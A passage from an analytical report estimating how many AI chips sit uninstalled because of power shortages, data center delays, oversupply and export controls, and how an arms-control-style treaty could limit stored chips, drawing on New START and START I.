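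Zitron may be right that investors misunderstood Microsoft's claim. But the 10-gigawatt difference between Microsoft's total capacity and its AI capacity is used for ordinary servers, so it doesn't show how many GPUs Microsoft bought and did not install. He also quotes Nadella's remark about chips "sitting in inventory" as if it were current, although Nadella made it eleven months earlier.

Microsoft's spending is a better test of whether it could have $100 billion of uninstalled GPUs. Its purchases of short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs, rose from about $17 billion to $27 billion a quarter over the fiscal year to June 2026. If the rise was steady, the year's total was about $88 billion. To have $100 billion of GPUs uninstalled, Microsoft would have had to install almost nothing it bought that year, while Azure's revenue growth reached 43%.

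The lower figure of $50 billion is harder to dismiss. Zitron values all the GPUs that Microsoft was running at about $50 billion, which looks small next to $88 billion of purchases in a single year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because some of the $88 billion was spent on CPUs and complete racks cost far more than the GPUs inside them. Even so, they are consistent with a stock of uninstalled chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

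### How many quarters of sales would that be?

Fortune reported that Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026. At that rate, Zitron's estimate equals 2.2 to 3.4 quarters of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Dividing by the latest quarter's sales understates the wait because earlier quarters were smaller. Nvidia's data center revenue in the previous quarter was $75.2 billion, according to *AI value chain*. If sales had been growing at the same 18% a quarter before that, $200 billion would cover Nvidia's last 2.6 quarters of sales and $300 billion the last 4.4. Epoch AI assumes a shorter lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

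The same figures show how little buyers could have installed. Suppose they had one quarter's purchases, about $45 billion in chips, uninstalled in July 2025 and bought another $281 billion over the following year. If $200 billion in chips remained uninstalled, they had installed about $127 billion. If $300 billion remained, they had installed only $27 billion, of which SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone accounts for about $12 billion, at $3.7 million to $4 million a rack.

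Zitron's $300 billion total also includes Broadcom's chips, which makes his claim somewhat easier to defend. If they were a sixth of the total, $250 billion of Nvidia hardware would be uninstalled, and buyers would have installed $77 billion. That is still well below the $115 billion that Nvidia sold in the year to January 2025. It is also hard to reconcile with AWS growing 37% in the second quarter of 2026, which Xataka describes as its fastest rate in 18 quarters.

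The upper end of Zitron's range is therefore very unlikely. The lower end, with the same allowance for Broadcom, comes to about two quarters of Nvidia's sales, at the edge of what Epoch AI considers plausible. However, Zitron is describing chips that are stuck, and a two-quarter lag also includes time for assembly, shipping and installation.

Some buyers install GPUs much faster than he suggests. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus listed 220,000 GPUs online at Colossus 2. State of AI's *Compute Index* cites a post by Elon Musk that put the number at 550,000 by 25 September, but warns that the post is not a company filing. If Musk is right, SpaceX installed about $18 billion of GPUs at one site in three and a half months.

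### Chips the comparison misses

A list of large American data centers can't include every running chip. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A list of only the chips those five run would miss nearly 30% of the total, or up to about 9 of the 30 gigawatts. Even that would explain only part of Zitron's estimate that about half of the hardware sold is uninstalled or unpowered. A list would probably include some other owners, since SpaceX and CoreWeave are easy to find. But the five companies also run chips in rented halls and older buildings, which a search for newly announced sites would overlook.

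Retired chips also widen the gap, because Epoch AI's total of chips sold still includes them. Chips sold before 2024 made up about 8% of the computing power at the end of 2025, but older chips use more electricity for the same work. At the H100's efficiency, they would need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, or 11% of the total. Most of them are probably still running, so the correction for retired chips is smaller than that.

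Epoch AI argues that a lasting power bottleneck would eventually cut chip sales. This also counts against Zitron's argument, unless buyers are hoarding chips, as Amazon seems to have done when it took racks early to secure its supply.

At the 2% a month calculated earlier for Amazon's racks, $200 billion to $300 billion of waiting hardware would cost its owners $4 billion to $6 billion a month. Over a year, that is 6% to 9% of the $760 billion that Xataka says the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. The companies could afford to hoard chips at this scale for a year, and might do so if they thought losing their place in the queue would cost more.

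Power shortages might also be slow to show up in Nvidia's sales. According to the Saudi newspaper *Okaz*, Morgan Stanley expects the shortages to hurt smaller suppliers more than Nvidia and Broadcom, whose market power and contracts protect them.

### What forecasts of a power shortage mean for stored chips

Morgan Stanley also estimated in October 2026 that American data center developers would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need, Singh reports. Epoch AI's figures imply that each GB200 GPU needs about 3 kilowatts of data center capacity, so 32 gigawatts would run nearly 11 million of them, worth about $590 billion at $4 million a rack. Nobody would buy that many GPUs and leave them uninstalled for two years, because buyers who see a shortage coming can order fewer chips, build data centers abroad or generate their own electricity.

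Many data centers are trying to generate their own power. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site generation. The IEA calculates that an on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its load, so those orders could supply about 44 to 58 gigawatts of data centers if all were delivered. Morgan Stanley calls its shortfall "net", so it may already account for some of this generation. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that power will not be a problem for AI growth in the United States.

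In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a grid connection, and no project can proceed until it passes. The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that the pause puts 49.8 gigawatts at risk, about 20% of planned American capacity, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*.

Few of those projects can have chips waiting, because a developer without a grid connection usually has no finished hall. SemiAnalysis counted more than 410 gigawatts of requests to connect to the Texas grid in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand, and considered 311 gigawatts of them "phantom". The owners most at risk are those who expected a connection in 2027 and have already ordered racks for that date, but their number can't be determined from the 49.8-gigawatt figure.

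In April 2026, Bloomberg used data from Sightline Climate, a market research firm, to report that between a third and a half of the American data centers planned for that year would be late or cancelled. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* gives 12 to 16 gigawatts planned and 5 under construction. If developers delayed 30% to 50% of 12 gigawatts, the delayed data centers would have held 17,000 to 28,000 GB300 racks, worth roughly $70 billion to $110 billion.

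That is an upper limit and probably far too high. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline's list consists mostly of large announced projects, which are the most likely to slip. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for sites the large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented space in North America. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the model they are defending.

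Using satellite images, SynMax's *Placing the Bust* found that developers had not yet cleared land for 10% of the data center capacity planned for 2026, compared with 39% for 2027. Clearing land is an early step in construction, so some of the other 90% could still open late. But the figures suggest that the projects with no visible progress are mostly due after 2026, and suppliers don't deliver racks to sites without buildings.

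Chips are more likely to sit uninstalled when a nearly finished building runs a few months late. DataOne, the developer of a New Jersey data center for the GPU cloud Nebius, promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that about 25 megawatts were working in mid-December. If Nebius had already bought hardware for the rest, up to 25,000 GPUs would have had nowhere to be installed.

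Core Scientific, which was building sites for CoreWeave, planned to begin handing them over by mid-2025 and to deliver 250 megawatts by the end of the year. Permits, weather and a redesign for GB200 racks delayed its campus in Denton, Texas. This delay seems to be why CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast in November 2025. The full 250 megawatts would run about 83,000 GPUs. By the earlier estimates from CoreWeave's accounts, the delay affected 21,000 to 50,000.

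The next large case could be Oracle's campus in New Mexico. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would hand the site over to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect no power there until 2029, because regulators have not approved the gas pipeline that would supply the site's fuel cells. Buyers commit to chips one to two years ahead, so Oracle may already have ordered racks for a 2027 handover. If SemiAnalysis is right, Oracle will have to find room elsewhere for any racks it has ordered, postpone their delivery or store them.

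## Chips left idle by oversupply and export bans

Chips also go unused where power is plentiful, either because the owner has no customer for them or because a government blocks their sale after they are made. Weak demand mostly idles chips already installed in racks. An export ban affects chips wherever they are when it takes effect, and many are in suppliers' warehouses.

### H100 rents after the 2023 shortage

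Rental prices are the best public sign of idle chips, since an owner who can't fill a cluster usually cuts the price. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI hosting company Featherless AI, described the first large price drop in his October 2024 essay *$2 H100s*. At the height of the 2023 shortage, renters paid more than $8 an hour for an H100. By the time he wrote, several resale sites offered them for less than $2.

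In 2023, start-ups that wanted to train their own large models signed multi-year contracts to rent H100s, often paying part in advance. A year later, many had found it cheaper to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They still owed the rent, so they resold the hours they didn't need. New GPU clouds had also ordered H100s during the shortage, and those chips came online just as the start-ups were reselling their hours.

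Falling rents rarely give an owner a reason to unplug a chip. An H100 needs roughly 1.8 kilowatts of data center power, based on Epoch AI's figures, so at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. The owner has already paid for the chip and has to pay for the building either way, so renting the chip out at $1 an hour is still much better than storing it. The glut of 2024 therefore probably put few H100s into storage. It mostly meant unsold hours on machines that were ready to run.

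### Unused data centers in China

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Companies and local governments there had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and developers had finished at least 150 of them by the end of 2024.

The magazine took the 80% from two Chinese news outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, without explaining how it was measured. The figure is an upper limit and covers only new capacity, so it can't be applied to all AI chips in China. It also doesn't distinguish among halls with no customers, halls that are busy for a few hours a day, and halls where engineers are still testing the servers.

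The rental prices the magazine reported are better evidence of a glut. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from roughly $4.30 to $1.80 per GPU-hour. The lower rate is close to what resold H100 time cost in the American market at the end of 2024. Many of the Chinese sites were in remote regions with cheap electricity. Those locations suit training models but are poor for answering users' requests quickly, which was where demand was growing by 2025.

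Demand in China has since overtaken supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the country's 2026 supply of AI chips at up to 3.5 million, against demand for far more than 5 million. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that year to cover part of the shortfall. Probably few working H100s still have no users, though sites with less capable chips or far from customers may still have unused capacity.

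### The recovery of 2026 and the slump in November

Rents outside China recovered as well. An index of what specialized GPU clouds charge for the H100, by then four years old, rose during 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek account of an Axios article. The hourly rent for the B300, a newer Nvidia GPU, rose 70%, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The B300 prices come from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity.

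GPU rental prices fell in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarizes the article in Chinese. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, by Sen, covers a later SemiAnalysis report on SpaceX, which rents out part of its Colossus capacity.

| Rental | Period | Fall | Basis | Source |
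|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, by the hour | End of October to 24 November | 7% | Liquid Compute's index | The Business Times |
| B200, on demand | 8 to 24 November | 8.8% | Index by the price tracker Ornn | NOWnews |
| Two Blackwell GPUs, for three to five years | Against the October average | Up to 20% | Cheah, on leases he had just agreed | NOWnews |
| Small Blackwell clusters at SpaceX | One week | 20–35%, to $10–12 an hour | SemiAnalysis | Sen |
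| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, for several years | A few weeks | 30–40% | An unnamed executive at an AI hosting company | NOWnews |

The two indexes fell by less than a tenth. The larger falls come from particular deals and price quotes, and sellers who most needed a tenant probably offered the biggest discounts. An index may also miss private discounts. NOWnews notes that most computing capacity is traded under long private contracts, so published prices cover only a small part of the market. Quotes for similar hardware can also differ widely, as SpaceX's reduced price was still well above Liquid Compute's price for a B300.

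Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a general surplus of chips. In 2024, by contrast, rents had dropped by about three quarters from their peak.

Much of the new supply came from Asia. On 16 November the United States announced a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centers. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said GPU clouds in the region that had sold to Tencent and other Chinese companies now had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". He declined to name them. His company would profit from such trades, but other evidence supports his account. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had already told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to customers from outside China. One Singapore-based group said it was hard to find enough such customers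 outside the United States.

Some AI developers had also rented too much computing capacity. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in The Information, relies on brokers' accounts, which the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports in more detail. One broker described a well-known start-up that was reselling capacity even though its main AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another had always expected developers to rent out their clusters between training runs, so some of this resale is routine. At a GPU trading event in the United States, 59% of attendees were sellers and 23% were buyers, according to NOWnews, but people with spare capacity had the most reason to attend.

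TechCrunch reported on 3 December that three price trackers, SemiAnalysis, Ornn and Silicon Data, all considered GPU rents relatively stable. Based on this, United Daily News suggests that the problem may be how capacity is distributed rather than demand. However, the trackers' data come mostly from GPU clouds, while hyperscalers account for most demand.

Demand could still weaken. Prices for tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the corporate payments company Ramp, which tracks AI spending, told Axios that the heaviest corporate users of AI were slowing their spending fastest. If AI developers earn less while paying more for GPUs, some will give up capacity. By contrast, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the world's computing infrastructure was severely underbuilt, but OpenAI was raising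 money to build more of it.

Manufacturers' lead times point to scarcity, too. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a Taiwanese report that new orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive for B300s and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300s. Servers can go unsold despite these waits if they were built for buyers who can no longer use them. A seller with B300s in stock can deliver them half a year sooner than the factory can, and server suppliers were advertising quick delivery along with lower prices.

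### How an idle chip ends up in a warehouse

Operators can rent most of the spare Asian capacity to new users without moving the hardware. An American company, for example, can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. The chips go into storage only if someone decides to remove them from their racks.

One reason to keep chips uninstalled is to resell them. CNBC reported that sellers discussed deals for thousands of Nvidia B300s in the ten days or so after the US announced a rule tightening limits on China's remote access to AI chips. Jack Duhamel, the president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the rule as its reason for selling. The GPUs appeared to be meant for data centers that would rent them to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. This suggests that many had never been installed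 and were in storage when they came up for sale. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* found no confirmed buyers.

Replacement by newer chips is slower and more predictable. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour each, below Ornn's price of $6.53. SpaceX also plans to install Nvidia's next generation in 2027. If it ran short of electricity and couldn't rent out the H200s, it might give their 64 megawatts to the newer chips, and the 50,000 used GPUs would have to go elsewhere. The H200s would earn about $180 million a month if fully rented at $5 an hour, so SpaceX has good reason to find a tenant first. Musk has said Anthropic will probably keep renting from SpaceX and might want another 10 gigawatts.

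Chips also go where they sell for the most. A B300 server that costs about $600,000 on the international market sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and for up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market in November, according to Stan. Owners of servers in Southeast Asia that have lost their customers could sell them for several times the international price by smuggling them into China.

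Some restricted hardware does reach China. A Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, found a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data center that a Chinese company had pledged as collateral for a loan. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell GB300 racks in China. Reporters identified the rack by entering its serial number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte of Taiwan as the assembler but did not identify the first buyer.

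A second company active at the same site had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs papers described the goods as "storage chassis" at about $264,000 each, which is too much for a storage chassis but normal for a server with Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs. At that price, the shipment would have been about 42 servers. An inspector who relied on the customs description could have missed any chips in the shipment.

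### Nvidia's H20s and H200s for China

The H20 was a weakened GPU that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but in May it recorded a smaller one of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. The charge covered purchase commitments as well as inventory, so it can't be converted into a number of finished GPUs. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

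In the summer of 2025 the US government agreed to license H20 sales to China, and in August Nvidia accepted that the government would take 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July 2025, but it sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere. Total H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million. The rest of the stock was still unsold half a year after the ban, when the US government was no longer the main obstacle.

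The H200, the H100's successor with more memory, had a similar history on a larger scale. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and that eligible chips were subject to a 25% tariff when they entered the country. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore had to cross the Pacific twice to reach a Chinese buyer.

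Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. In November 2026 Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

These 600,000 H200s are the largest stock of stored chips for which any news organization has published a count. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the stock equals about 600,000 H100e, roughly 2.6 times the computing power of the racks Amazon expected to receive in August and about 1.4% of the estimated world stock. Running the chips would take around 765 megawatts of server power. The count comes from a single report based on unnamed sources, and neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government has confirmed it.

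Nvidia had probably not recorded most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as sales in the quarter to 25 October, and may not have sold them at all. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China that quarter. At Epoch AI's low price of $22,000 for an H100, that would pay for about 110,000 chips, close to the 100,000 that would have got through if all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 each. At the same price, the 600,000 chips would have cost over $13 billion.

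Licensing began in January, so the stock can't have been waiting for more than about ten months. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive until the board reinstated Huang six days later, said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. The halt keeps the stock from growing, but no outlet has reported a new destination for the chips already in it. Some of the H20s went to another country. The H200s could too, if the United States allowed it, and they should be easy to sell because used H200s rent for more than $5 an hour.

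### The halt in Southeast Asia

The American rule of November 2026 took effect on the 19th, three days after its announcement. According to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100e, or four GB300 racks. Almost any data center with a large Chinese customer would exceed it.

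Data centers that already served such customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. One cloud executive said nobody knew how to apply, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* adds that it was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

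Servers already on their way to those countries would then wait with the assembler, a shipper or a distributor. A finished data hall in Malaysia may have power and no chips, the opposite of the problem at Amazon's sites. Thailand had about 30 data centers under construction, and its vice minister for commerce warned that new projects without American approval might not be completed, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

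No one has published the number of servers held back. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that includes some sales to Taiwan and China, so it doesn't show how much the four countries bought. Individual projects give some idea of the scale. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to lease computing capacity to ByteDance, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. At $600,000 for a server with eight B300s, that would have bought about 6,700 GPUs. A deal between Tencent and Oracle covers 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia. If a halt stopped an order of that size before delivery, the supplier would be left with nearly twice as many GPUs as Amazon expected to take early in a typical month.

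Suppliers should be able to sell such a stock fairly quickly, at least while new B300s take six months or more to arrive, because a buyer in Texas with a data hall ready can take a server that can't go to Malaysia. The discounts in November suggest that suppliers were already doing this, but had to lower their prices.

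## How much storage a limit on uninstalled chips would have to allow

No treaty limits the number of AI chips each country can hold. Such a limit would already count chips in storage, but negotiators might still want a separate, smaller limit on those. Inspectors can check what a running chip does, but a stored chip is easier to hide or move, and its owner could install it soon after the treaty broke down. The closest precedents are the agreements between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear missiles, which also had to deal with weapons that were finished but not deployed.

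### What the nuclear treaties limited

The *New START Treaty*, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether or not they were deployed. Launchers are the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles. A country at both limits would therefore have 100 undeployed launchers and bombers, or 12.5% of the total. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

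The 12.5% margin did not cap the amount of equipment out of use, because a country that deployed fewer than 700 missiles and bombers could keep more launchers empty. The Arms Control Association reports that in March 2022 the United States had 800 launchers and bombers and 686 deployed missiles and bombers, which left 114, or 14%, out of use.

The margin also applied to launchers, whereas missiles are the part of the system kept in warehouses. New START limited where non-deployed missiles could be kept, but not how many a country could have. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) explains that each country had to keep them at listed bases, factories, and storage or repair sites, and had to finish any move between sites within 30 days. Each missile had its own identifier in a shared database, and a country would have violated the treaty if one of its missiles was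 found anywhere other than its listed location.

The earlier START I treaty, signed in 1991, capped some stored missiles. It allowed each side 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, at most 125 of them for launchers on trains, as well as 110 non-deployed mobile launchers and 50 storage and repair facilities (US State Department, *START Treaty*). It set no overall limit on stored missiles for submarines and silos (*START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis (part 2)*).

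Mobile missiles were probably singled out because a truck can reload away from any known site. New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* criticized New START for dropping this cap, since a Russian launcher could in theory travel with a vehicle carrying any number of spare missiles. The Arms Control Association answers that both sides agreed to ban systems designed for rapid reloading, and that spare missiles mattered less once launchers were limited.

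According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1991 treaty reflected late Cold War suspicion, and by 2010 the two sides cared less about closing off every way to cheat. The United States and China would probably begin a chip treaty with a level of suspicion closer to that of 1991.

### Why missile stocks held steady

Kristensen's *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* lists 449 US Minuteman III missiles in silos and 321 missiles at storage and maintenance sites in Utah as of September 2012. Of those 321, 58 were retired Peacekeepers and 263 were Minuteman IIIs. Eight years later, the Arms Control Association counted 397 deployed Minuteman IIIs and 261 non-deployed. The stored number was nearly the same, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same sites.

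Stored missiles made up 37% of these Minuteman IIIs in 2012 and 40% in 2020, well above the 24% estimated earlier for AI chips. New START allowed a large stored share because the number was predictable and inspectors knew where the missiles were.

The missiles in storage served a force that had stopped growing and had used the same model for decades. *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen 2018) reports that the Air Force planned to start replacing the Minuteman III in 2029. Officials could therefore estimate years ahead how many missiles would be in storage. Most AI chips in storage are waiting to be installed, and their number rises whenever sales increase.

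The treaty's margin also matched equipment that officials could name in advance, whereas nobody can draw up a similar list of the data centers that will open late next year. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, says the department expected up to two Trident submarines to be in long overhauls at any time. Two submarines with 20 tubes each account for 40 of the 100 launchers in the margin. The Air Force kept another 50 silos empty but ready for use.

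A 12.5% limit would be very strict for chips. A country whose holdings tripled every year would have to put every chip into service within about six weeks of its sale. If that took a full quarter, the country's holdings could grow no more than about 1.7-fold a year.

The United States and Russia needed time to reach the margin of non-deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed, and the treaty gave them seven years. In its first count, in 2011, 242 of 1,124 American missiles and bombers (22%) were non-deployed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*.

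### When half the new sites open six months late

Suppose a country holds 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e), triples its holdings every year and normally puts chips into service one quarter after their sale. Suppose also that the sites meant for half of its deliveries open two quarters late if they are due in the next six months. Sites due after that open on time.

| Months since the first missed opening | Chips held (H100e) | Not in service if all sites opened on time | Not in service with the delay | Share with the delay |
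|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 24% |
| 3 | 13.2 million | 3.2 million | 4.4 million | 33% |
| 6 | 17.3 million | 4.2 million | 6.9 million | 40% |
| 9 | 22.8 million | 5.5 million | 7.1 million | 31% |
| 12 | 30.0 million | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 24% |

The growth-and-lag formula used earlier gives the peak. Chips for sites that open on time wait one quarter, so 76% of them are in service, while chips for late sites wait three quarters, so 44% of them are in service. The average is 60%, so 40% of the country's chips are out of service. If the delays continued instead of easing, that share would stay at 40%, and the country would have 12 million H100e waiting at the end of the year.

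The share of chips that are waiting returns to normal within a year, but the number waiting never falls. By month 12 it is slightly higher than at the peak of the delay, because the country is buying many more chips. An inspector who saw only the number could not tell whether it was high because of a construction failure or because of a year of growth.

At the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the same delay would raise the share from 21% to 36%. For a country whose holdings grew by half each year, the share would rise from 10% to 18%.

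These shares include chips that crews are already connecting and testing. If the limit covered only chips not yet fixed in place, the normal share would be lower, but a delay would raise it by a larger proportion, because the whole delay is spent in storage. Suppose connection and testing take the last four weeks of a normal 13-week wait. The delay then raises the stored share from 17% to 35%, or from 10% to 29% if they take eight weeks. A limit on stored chips alone can therefore be lower, but it needs proportionally more room above the normal share.

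Assuming that half of all deliveries slip by six months is a severe test. Half is the upper end of Sightline Climate's disputed estimate of the share of American data centers late or cancelled in 2026. If only a tenth of deliveries slipped by six months, the uninstalled share would peak at 27%. The GB200 faults of early 2025 may be the closest real case to the severe test.

### Four ways to write the limit

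The next table shows how much storage four kinds of limit would have to allow. In the flat case, the country also starts with 10 million H100e but buys only enough to replace a fifth of its chips each year, so its holdings stop growing. All the figures are calculated.

| What the ceiling limits | Tripling, no delay | Tripling, peak of delay | Flat, no delay | Flat, peak of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
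| Number of waiting chips (H100e) | 2.4 million, rising to 7.2 million in a year | 6.9 million | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Waiting chips as a share of holdings | 24% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Waiting chips as a multiple of last quarter's deliveries | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Longest wait for any chip | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months | 9 months |

START I set a fixed cap on mobile missiles. A fixed cap on uninstalled chips would be easy to state and check, and it would work well for a country with flat holdings, but it would fail quickly during fast growth. A country that started with 2.4 million waiting chips would reach a ceiling of 3 million within three months, even if all its sites opened on time. A ceiling of 7.5 million would leave enough room for delayed sites, but at the start it would let the country keep 75% of its chips in storage. Some buyers would break the limit innocently,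 because they install promptly but buy more each quarter. If the ceiling counted chips instead of computing power, an owner could get around it by storing only the newest and most powerful ones.

A limit set as a share of holdings adjusts as a country's holdings grow, but not when their growth rate changes. A 40% ceiling would just about cover the delay during a boom, but it would allow eight times the normal uninstalled stock once holdings flattened out. It would also be difficult for small or new owners to meet, because a company that has just received its first racks has 100% of its chips uninstalled. Large owners can have the same problem when they build in stages, as SpaceX did at Colossus, where up to a third of the computing power could have been waiting at the end of 2025.

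A limit on the share of a whole country's chips that can be uninstalled would smooth this out, because some companies' sites open while others are late. The government would have to divide the allowance among companies or let them trade it. Owners could evade the limit by keeping obsolete chips plugged in, which would enlarge the total that the share is measured against. They would have more reason to do so if the treaty counted chips instead of H100e.

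A limit based on deliveries would work better than one based on holdings, because the chips waiting in normal times are roughly the ones that arrived in the last quarter, whatever the growth rate. A ceiling of twice last quarter's deliveries would cover the six-month delay in both the tripling and the flat case, but it would fail when deliveries stop. Colossus grew in batches of 100,000 or more GPUs, which by Epoch AI's estimates came online in September 2024, February 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. In a quarter between batches, the ceiling could drop almost to zero while crews were still installing the last batch. The owners of the H200s held in Hong Kong would have the same problem, since Nvidia stopped shipping more.

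Averaging deliveries over the past year would reduce this problem but require a higher multiple. In the tripling case, waiting chips equal 1.4 times the average quarter's deliveries in normal times and 2.4 times at the peak of the delay. A more basic weakness is that a country could raise its ceiling by buying more chips, which a country preparing to break the treaty would want to do anyway. Companies could also inflate deliveries by selling the same racks back and forth, unless inspectors tracked each chip by serial number.

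A limit on storage time would apply to how long each chip has been waiting, regardless of the size of the stock. If the limit were six months, with exceptions for chips whose owner had declared that the site would be late, about 1.2 million of the 6.9 million waiting chips would be past the limit at the peak of the delay. Three months later, 1.6 million would be. Both figures are about 7% of the country's holdings, so inspectors could examine the exceptions one site at a time.

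Under a time limit, owners of spare parts would need a small permanent allowance, because a spare may legitimately wait years before something fails. An owner whose site was indefinitely delayed, as Oracle's New Mexico campus might be, would also need one unless it could move the racks elsewhere.

The exceptions are also the easiest part to abuse. A company that wanted a reserve could build slowly on purpose and declare each postponement. Inspectors could ask the utility to confirm that power was unavailable, and could use satellite images to check whether construction had stopped. They could not easily tell whether a developer had chosen a slow contractor on purpose. A treaty could limit the abuse by capping all exceptions at, say, 10% of holdings, which would still cover the 7% in this example.

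Of the four limits, the time limit best allows for legitimate delays, because it can be the same length at any rate of growth. It depends on inspectors knowing when each chip's storage period starts and ends.

### When a chip starts and stops counting

If a treaty counted only chips that cloud companies owned, Amazon could drop its Early Rack Receipt process and leave the racks with its suppliers.

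START I and New START avoided this by counting a missile from when it first left a production facility, regardless of who had paid for it. Under New START, Russia also had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk factory, according to the Arms Control Association.

Applying the same rule to chips would require choosing which factory starts the clock. If the clock started when a rack left the assembler, the assembler could evade the limit by keeping finished racks on its own premises. If it started at the packaging plant, where the chip itself is finished, the limit would be harder to evade, but the ceiling would have to be several weeks higher because every chip's normal wait would include assembly.

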